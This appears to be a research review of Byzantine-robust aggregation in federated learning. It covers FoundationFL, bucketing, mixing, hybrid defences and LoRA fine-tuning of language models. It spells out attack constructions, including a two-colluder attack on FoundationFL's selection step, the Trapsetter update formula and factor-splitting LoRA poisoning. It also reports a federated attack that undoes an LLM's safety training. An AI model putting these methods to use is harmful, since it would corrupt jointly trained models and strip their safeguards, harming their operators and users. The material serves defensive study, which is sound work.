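The scoring formula seems to allow a stronger attack that the paper doesn't test. For example, two of 20 clients could be Byzantine, with all honest values between −1 and 1. One attacker sends −300 in every coordinate and the other sends −100. The first attacker's vector becomes $g_{\min}$, so its score is zero. In each coordinate, the second attacker's value is about 101 from $g_{\max}$ and 200 from $g_{\min}$, while every honest value is within 2 of $g_{\max}$. The server therefore selects the −100 vector and adds ten copies of it.

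A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end now keeps 26 values, ten of them −100, and returns about −38. Without FoundationFL, it would have dropped both attackers' values and returned a normal value. The median withstands two attackers, but with five, malicious vectors make up 15 of the 30, and the attackers can move the result as far as they like. Blanchard and colleagues warned in 2017 about a similar pair of colluders.

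This calculation conflicts with the claim that the method tolerates 45% malicious clients. That figure holds for the tested attacks, but none of them targets the selection step. The two attacks the paper calls adaptive come from *A Little Is Enough*, published six years earlier. Fang and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't see the added updates, but hiding them gives little protection, because anyone who knows the clients' updates can work out which one the server will copy.

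Their convergence proof doesn't apply to the tested method, because it assumes that the server computes the extra updates from a clean dataset, which that method doesn't have.

### A test with rankings instead of updates

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Edges are Equally Robust*, tested FoundationFL in federated ranking learning, where the network's weights keep their random starting values. Each client sends a ranking of the network's connections by importance instead of numerical updates, and the server adds up the ranks and keeps the top share of connections.

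Because one client can change a connection's total only by a limited amount, the VEM attack concentrates on connections close to the cut-off, where a small change decides whether the server keeps them. With FoundationFL in place, the attacked model lost 66.25% of its accuracy when 10% of the clients were malicious and 72.50% when 20% were.

Gong and colleagues don't name the dataset for this test. Without FoundationFL, the same attack removed about 65% and 72% of the accuracy on CIFAR-10. If this test also used CIFAR-10, adding FoundationFL made practically no difference.

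They explain that extreme values have little meaning in rankings, so the server's choice of update becomes essentially random. They also consider the median and the trimmed mean unsuitable for rankings, so the test probably left out the rules that FoundationFL is meant to strengthen. Adding up ranks amounts to averaging them, and FoundationFL with plain averaging had already failed in its inventors' test, with 13% accuracy under Gaussian noise. The result shows that the method doesn't carry over to ranking systems, but it is weak evidence about FoundationFL with ordinary updates.

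### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Two older steps change the updates before the rule is applied. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi introduced the first in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022). In each round the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups called buckets, and applies a robust rule to the averages. With $s$ updates in a bucket, the variance between averages of honest updates is $s$ times smaller. But one attacker can contaminate a whole bucket, so the share of corrupted averages can be up to $s$ times the share of attackers. They reported that buckets of two improved the accuracy of Krum, the median and RFA on non-IID MNIST.

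Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in N(i)} x_j$$

"Fixing by Mixing" proves that adding a mixing step to a standard robust rule reduces its squared error to the order of the corruption fraction times the variance of the honest updates. No rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The paper also reports clearly better accuracy than earlier methods on non-IID data.

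The two steps give different results in the earlier four-client example. Mixing turns each honest update into (4, 5, 6), the exact honest mean, and the attacker's into (0.33, 0.67, 1). Krum, the median and the trimmed mean then all return (4, 5, 6), whereas Krum without mixing was off by 5.20. With buckets of two, one of the two buckets always contains the attacker's update, and the median of the two bucket averages is the plain mean of all four updates, (2, 2.5, 3).

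Mixing also limits an attacker who stays close to the honest updates. In the example with 20 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, malicious vectors enter the honest clients' averages only if they are shifted by less than about $1\sigma$ per coordinate. They then make up 5 of the 15 vectors in each average, so they shift it by at most about a third of $\sigma$, compared with $1.40\sigma$ under Krum alone.

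Mixing still requires the server to guess the number of attackers. To guard against five, it leaves the five most distant updates out of every average. If those updates come from honest clients with rare data, mixing can suppress them much as the older rules do.

### Why bucketing scored 41.1% in FLPoison

These gains are hard to reconcile with FLPoison, where bucketing averaged 41.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under model poisoning, compared with 57.2% for the plain mean. This may be because the attackers were spread over too many buckets.

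Suppose the server sorts 20 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, into ten buckets of two. The attackers contaminate five buckets if no two of them land together:

$$\frac{\binom{10}{5}\,2^5}{\binom{20}{5}} = \frac{8064}{15504} \approx 0.52$$

In about 52% of rounds, half the buckets are contaminated. One of the middle two values can then be malicious, so the attackers can move the median to any value.

But FLPoison did not use these numbers or the median. Zhang and colleagues applied Krum to the buckets, and the share of attackers differed between their two training algorithms. The table assumes buckets of two.

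| Setting | Buckets | Contaminated buckets | Honest majority of buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above, 5 attackers among 20 | 10 | up to 5 | lost in 52% of rounds |
| FLPoison with FedOpt, 4 among 20 | 10 | up to 4 | always kept |
| FLPoison with FedSGD, 24 among 50 | 25 | about 18 on average | kept in about 1 round in 23 million |

The FedSGD runs are the main problem. Krum alone could still reject random noise there, because each of the 26 honest updates had enough honest neighbours. After bucketing, only about seven of the 25 averages are clean. Krum's usual formula would give −1 neighbours if the server assumed 24 attackers, so the program must have used a different number, but no number of neighbours can make the clean averages a majority.

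By a rough calculation, the 48% corruption fraction could account for nearly all of bucketing's shortfall. If accuracy fell to 10% in every FedSGD run with an attack, and bucketing matched the average defence in the runs without one, its FedSGD average on CIFAR-10 would be about 17%. Its FedOpt runs would then have to average about 65% to give 41.1% overall. That 65% is about 6 points below the average over all defences without an attack, which was 71.2%.

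On MNIST, the same calculation leaves only 58% for the FedOpt runs, compared with 95% without an attack. Krum probably contributed to the low figure. Four attackers contaminate four separate buckets in 69% of rounds. Krum then needs more than $2\times4+2$ buckets, and there are exactly that many, so its condition narrowly fails. Even without bucketing, Krum did worse than the plain mean in those FedOpt runs on IID MNIST.

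The low score is therefore good evidence against combining bucketing with Krum when nearly half the clients are malicious. It provides little evidence about bucketing with the median when there are few attackers. Krum alone, at 60.2%, is also a better baseline than the plain mean for judging the effect of bucketing. Compared with Krum alone, bucketing lowered the score by 19 points on CIFAR-10.

### Choosing a rule in every round

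A server can also keep several rules and choose among them during training. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* tests two ways of doing this when the server knows neither the attack nor the number of attackers.

Hybrid-R needs a small clean dataset. In each round, the server runs every rule in its pool, tests each resulting model on the clean examples, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Hybrid-NR needs no clean data. The server also runs every rule, but then uses FreqFed to combine their outputs as if they were updates. FreqFed is a 2024 method that clusters updates after filtering out rapid variation between coordinates.

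The tests used 30 clients, 100 rounds and non-IID versions of HAR, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. Hybrid-R had 100 clean examples. The attacks included IPM, Min-Max, sign flipping and two backdoor attacks, and up to 50% of the clients were attackers.

No rule did well against every attack. Centered clipping failed completely on all three datasets against an attack that exploits its use of momentum. FreqFed withstood IPM and a backdoor attack called Neurotoxin separately, but failed when half the attackers used one and half used the other, because the mixture disrupted its clustering. Combining attacks doesn't always do more damage, though. Balance, a rule that compares updates with one computed from clean data, lost more than 40 points of accuracy to Neurotoxin alone but less when the attackers combined it with another attack.

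Both hybrids lost well under 10 points on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, averaged over the attacks, when 30% to 50% of clients were malicious. They also held up when attackers switched methods between rounds. They avoided the worst failures, though other defences sometimes did better against a given attack.

Balance and Hybrid-R had the same 100 clean examples, a control missing from FLPoison's test of FLTrust, and Hybrid-R did better against IPM, Min-Max and sign flipping. Using clean data to choose a rule can therefore work better than using it to judge each client. Using clean data this way doesn't always help, though. Under Min-Max on CIFAR-10, Hybrid-R could do worse than Hybrid-NR, possibly because the server reused the same examples so often that it overfitted to them.

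If half the clients are malicious, they can train honestly towards a different goal, and a server without clean data cannot tell which half to follow, so Hybrid-NR's good score at 50% must mean that the attacks were not the worst possible. The study is also limited because it measures damage by lost test accuracy, even for backdoors.

Krum, DnC and the trimmed mean also require the server to assume a number of attackers. The main text doesn't include the number used. If the server used the true number, it had information that the scenario doesn't allow.

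Running several rules also takes longer. On CIFAR-10, Hybrid-R took 1.33 seconds and Hybrid-NR 1.57, compared with 0.25 for FreqFed and 0.41 for DnC. The server could run the rules in parallel to save time.

### Trapsetter

The same paper introduces Trapsetter, an attack on its own defence. The attackers first train honestly to estimate where the global model will be after the next round, then search nearby for a model with very low accuracy on their own data. The search covers a grid in two directions, one pointing against the honest update and the other chosen at random.

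Once they have found this "trap", they send updates designed to move the server's average there. With $w$ as the current model, $\tilde w$ as the estimated next one and $\hat w$ as the trap, each of the $f$ attackers in the basic version sends the change

$$x_{\text{mal}} = \frac{1}{f}\left[n(\hat w - w) - (n-f)(\tilde w - w)\right]$$

If the estimate is right, the second term cancels the honest updates and the plain mean lands exactly on the trap. The attack uses the 2017 construction that let one client control the average, but splits the work among several attackers and aims at a nearby target. Each attacker also picks its own search radius and scale at random, so the malicious updates don't form an obvious cluster.

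When 30% to 50% of clients were malicious, Trapsetter lowered accuracy under Hybrid-R by 5 to 15 points more than the other attacks did, and the extra loss was sometimes slightly larger under Hybrid-NR. Trapsetter was consistently the strongest attack on HAR and Fashion MNIST. On Fashion MNIST with 40% malicious clients, a larger clean dataset reduced the damage.

*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* presents Trapsetter as an attack made for the hybrids, and IPM can do more damage to Krum and the trimmed mean. But the attackers aim at the plain mean and never simulate which rule the server will choose. An attacker might well do more damage by running the same pool of rules before sending anything, as Opt-ALIE does with a single rule.

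## Tests on language models

Most of the comparisons so far used small image networks. Organisations can also use federated learning to fine-tune a large language model together, and results from small networks may not carry over. *FedSecurity* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the data-mining conference KDD in 2024, raised this doubt early. It suggested that attacks and defences might both be less effective on models with so many parameters, and reported two tests on language models.

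### How large the tested models were

The sizes below are approximate. The perceptron's count assumes 100 hidden units, and compact transformers come in several versions.

| Model | Used in | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | FLPoison | 60,000 |
| Two-layer perceptron | Li, Ngai and Voigt's 2023 comparison | 80,000 |
| Compact convolutional transformer | The same comparison | 0.3 to 4 million |
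| ResNet-18 | FLPoison | 11 million |
| BERT, base version | FedSecurity | 110 million |
| Pythia-1B | FedSecurity | 1 billion |

Distances between honest updates grow with the number of parameters, which leaves more room for the one-coordinate attack that El Mhamdi and colleagues used in 2018. It can hide a change of about 245σ in LeNet-5, 3,300σ in ResNet-18 and 32,000σ in a model with a billion parameters. But an attacker who shifts all coordinates equally gains nothing from a larger model, since Krum's limit for 5 attackers among 20 clients is 1.40σ in any large model. The honest mean also gets longer as parameters are added, so the ratio of noise to gradient doesn't necessarily rise.

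The rules also take more compute and memory on larger models. With 20 clients, Krum compares 190 pairs of updates, which is about ten times the work of averaging at any model size. Memory is the bigger problem, since twenty updates of a billion parameters take up 40 GB at two bytes per parameter, and a rule that also uses each client's past updates must store far more.

Fine-tuning also differs from the earlier tests in that the model already works before training starts. In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024), Phi-3.5-Mini answered 56.9% of medical exam questions correctly before fine-tuning and about 64% after fine-tuning on such questions. A rule that rejected every update would therefore lose only 7 or 8 points, whereas the same rule would leave a network trained from scratch at the level of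 guessing. Tests on pretrained models should report the starting accuracy, because otherwise a rule that prevents all learning can look fairly good.

### FedSecurity's two language-model runs

Han and colleagues compared three defences, Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and RFA, on smaller networks. By default they used a ResNet-20 on non-IID CIFAR-10, with one attacker among ten clients. Sending random weights was among the most damaging of the four attacks they compared, and Multi-Krum brought accuracy close to the level without an attack. But Multi-Krum failed on a recurrent network trained on Shakespeare's text, where accuracy stopped improving, and FoolsGold failed on a convolutional network for FEMNIST.

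Multi-Krum was the only defence tested on the two language models. Defences such as FoolsGold were left out because storing the models from earlier rounds would take too much memory.

| | BERT | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Sorting newsgroup posts by topic | Biomedical questions (PubMedQA) |
| Clients | 10, one malicious | 7, one malicious |
| Attack | Model-replacement backdoor | Byzantine attack, presumably random weights, the paper's default |
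| Updates that Multi-Krum averages | 5 | 2 |
| Measure | Accuracy | Test loss |
| Result | Accuracy closer to the level without an attack | Most of the added loss removed |

Han and colleagues plot these results as curves and give no numbers in the text. Both attacks are relatively easy for Krum to detect, because random weights lie far from the honest updates and the malicious client in a model-replacement attack usually scales up its update so that the backdoor survives averaging. Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a backdoor worked. The two runs show that Multi-Krum can reject a crude update in a model of a billion parameters, but neither run used ALIE or IPM, the attacks that defeated it on small networks.

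In the Pythia run, the server also discarded at least four of the six honest updates in every round. Han and colleagues concluded from their experiments that nearly all existing defences are impractical, because they lower accuracy even when nobody attacks.

Storage also limited model size in their one test on real devices. The test used 70 clients on an edge-computing network, some with less than 500 MB of free storage, so they trained a logistic regression on MNIST instead of a language model.

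### What the server sees when clients send adapters

Clients that fine-tune a large model rarely send the whole model. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the change to $W$:

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and here $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling number. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536.

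Training only adapters removes much of the size problem. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a model with about 500 million parameters, using adapters with 1.09 million. The server therefore received vectors a tenth as long as those of a ResNet-18. Bigger models and higher adapter ranks produce longer vectors (29.9 million parameters for Phi-3.5-Mini in the 2024 test), but these are still much smaller than the full model.

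LoRA creates a different problem, because many systems aggregate the two factors separately. Suppose the factors are single numbers, and one client sends (1, 1) while another sends (3, 3). Their effective updates are the products, 1 and 9, with a mean of 5. But the server averages the factors to get (2, 2), and the product of those is 4. In general, leaving out the scaling, the error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i B_iA_i - \bar B\bar A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (B_i-\bar B)(A_i-\bar A)$$

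Averaging the two LoRA factors separately introduces an error that lowers the quality of the result even without an attacker. The error disappears if all clients have the same value for either factor, and it tends to grow as their data become less alike. *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) and *Beyond Factor Aggregation* (2026) propose other ways for the server to combine adapters.

The consequences are worse for a robust rule, because it is applied to the factors rather than to the effective update. Clients that send (2, 2) and (−2, −2) have made the same change to the model, yet a distance-based rule would treat them as far apart. Conversely, (0.1, 5) and (−0.1, 5) are close together but change the model in opposite directions. Honest clients are unlikely to end up with pairs like the first, since they all start the round from the same factors, but an attacker can choose any values. The guarantees for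 Krum or the median still hold for the factors, but they don't bound the error in the product.

The server could check the products instead, and for distance-based rules this need not be expensive. The inner product of two clients' updates can be computed from the factors alone:

$$\langle B_1A_1,\,B_2A_2\rangle = \mathrm{tr}\!\left[(B_1^{\top}B_2)(A_2A_1^{\top})\right]$$

Both matrices on the right are only $r$ by $r$. In the 4,096-by-4,096 example, this takes about half a million multiplications per pair, and the inner products give all the distances that Krum needs. The median and the trimmed mean are harder to fix because they need every entry of every product. Averaging products also raises the rank. The mean of five rank-8 updates can have rank 40, which doesn't fit into a rank-8 adapter, so the server must either send a larger adapter or compress the result.

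### Two poisoning papers from 2026

*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that exploits this gap. The malicious clients send factors that look ordinary one at a time but combine into a harmful update. The experiments used LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, ChatGLM2-6B and the much smaller GPT-2. Two of the ten clients were malicious, and the server averaged the factors separately.

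| Detection method | Attackers detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the length of each factor | 0% | 0% |
| FoolsGold | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Spectral signatures, which look for outliers in the main directions of variation | 0% | 13.65% |

FoolsGold's failure is unsurprising, since it looks for clients that act alike and these attackers worked independently. The paper shows that three detectors miss the attack, but Dong and colleagues did not run Krum, the median or the trimmed mean, so it does not show how the standard aggregation rules would perform. They suggest checking the product as a defence, with some loss of efficiency, but do not test this.

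The damage is also less clear than the detection rates. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, roughly doubled for LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-33B and rose from 21.3 to 70.1 for ChatGLM, but fell slightly for GPT-2. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference answer, stayed at 0.81 for LLaMA-33B. The paper gives conflicting BLEU results for LLaMA-13B, with a fall from 0.83 to 0.71 in the introduction and a rise from 0.77 to 0.83 in the results table.

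Cai and colleagues used the smaller models DistilBERT (67 million parameters), Pythia (160 million) and Qwen2.5. Five honest and two malicious clients fine-tuned them to classify news articles and questions by topic. The attack learns how honest updates relate to one another and imitates those patterns. On the AG News dataset, it lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points for DistilBERT, 26 for Pythia and 5.8 for Qwen2.5.

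Cai and colleagues did not test any named robust rule either. They used plots of distance and cosine similarity to judge how well the attack hides, and in those plots the malicious updates overlap with the honest ones. They call ALIE easy to detect because, in the same plots, its updates lie much closer to the aggregate than honest updates do. But a server that only rejects distant updates would keep ALIE's updates, and Krum would tend to prefer them. A detector that looks for suspiciously similar updates might catch ALIE, so how easy it is to detect depends on which defence the server uses.

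ALIE and Gaussian noise both reduced DistilBERT's accuracy but had much less effect on Qwen2.5. Larger models may be more resistant, though these two also differ in design and training. If Cai and colleagues used the standard ALIE formula, the shift with two attackers among seven clients was only 0.25 standard deviations, which is a mild attack on any model.

A better test of size keeps the model fixed and changes how much of it the clients train. Cai and colleagues did this with their own attack on a dataset of Yahoo questions:

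| Share trained | DistilBERT | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 | 63.3% | 49.1% | 53.9% |
| Rank 32 | 63.5% | 44.8% | 56.2% |
| Rank 128 | 61.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% |
| Rank 256 | – | – | 60.2% |
| All parameters | 52.6% | 52.4% | – |

Training more parameters made DistilBERT more vulnerable and Qwen2.5 less so, while Pythia showed no steady trend. The table includes runs without an attack only at rank 8, where accuracy was 70.9%, 64.0% and 68.3%, so some of the differences may come from how well the models learn in each setting. Still, the results don't support a simple rule that longer updates are easier to attack.

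### The nearest thing to a uniform comparison

A limited search up to October 2026 found no study that tests many robust rules against several attacks on models above one billion parameters, as FLPoison does for image networks. The closest matches were two narrower tests.

The older test, from 2024, used Phi-3.5-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. The group that developed the Blades library ran the test in it. Three of the 15 clients trained on data meant to undo the model's safety training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered after fine-tuning, as judged by an OpenAI model. Before fine-tuning, the share was 1.3%.

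| Rule | Honest clients hold medical questions | Honest clients hold maths problems | Half hold each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| Median | 84.5% | 40.5% | 80.0% |
| Geometric median | 83.5% | 46.5% | 76.0% |
| DnC | 1.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0% | 3.0% | 81.0% |

DnC almost completely blocked the attack on medical data but did worse than no defence on maths data, possibly because it discarded honest clients and so raised the attackers' share. Every rule failed on mixed data, with six medical clients, six maths clients and three attackers. The honest clients no longer form one group in this setting, and attackers who land in the same cluster as one half can give that cluster the majority.

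On the medical data, exam accuracy was no guide to whether a model was safe. All five methods scored between 63.5% and 64.7%, whether the model refused nearly every harmful request or answered most of them. In a separate run on three language models, the attack worked within only five rounds, and its effect persisted after the malicious clients had left.

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, had reported worse results for a similar attack, with six existing defences improving safety by at most 4 percentage points. They attribute this to honest and malicious clients both training the model to answer instructions directly and in detail, which makes their updates look alike. This may also explain why DnC and ClippedClustering did so well on the medical data, since multiple-choice exam questions have little in common with harmful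 requests.

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports the newer test. It shares several authors with the attack paper by Cai and colleagues. The paper compares its own method, HMP-GAE, with three older defences, changing only the aggregation rule. HMP-GAE trains a small neural network on the relations among groups of clients' updates to weight each client. Two of the seven clients were malicious. The table shows accuracy averaged over 50 rounds. Only the Llama model has more than a billion parameters.

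| Rule | AG News, Qwen-2.5 (0.5B) | AG News, Llama-3.2 (1.2B) | Yahoo, Qwen-2.5 | Yahoo, Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 85.7% | 89.2% | 54.1% | 62.5% |
| FoolsGold | 88.0% | 89.6% | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| FLTrust | 87.5% | 90.2% | 56.5% | 64.6% |
| HMP-GAE | 89.0% | 91.4% | 61.1% | 66.5% |

HMP-GAE beats the next-best rule by 0.7 to 1.2 points, but the table doesn't show how much scores vary across repeated runs. The table also has no row for plain averaging or for training without an attack, so it doesn't show how much damage the attack would have done or how much of it any rule prevented. The comparison used only one attack, and the winning rule again comes from the people who ran the comparison.

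The weights each rule gave to individual clients on AG News are more informative. Multi-Krum included malicious clients in the average in some rounds, each with a fifth of the weight. FLTrust gave them weights that overlapped with those of honest clients, despite its clean data. FoolsGold excluded both malicious clients, but in most rounds it also gave one of the five honest clients almost no weight.
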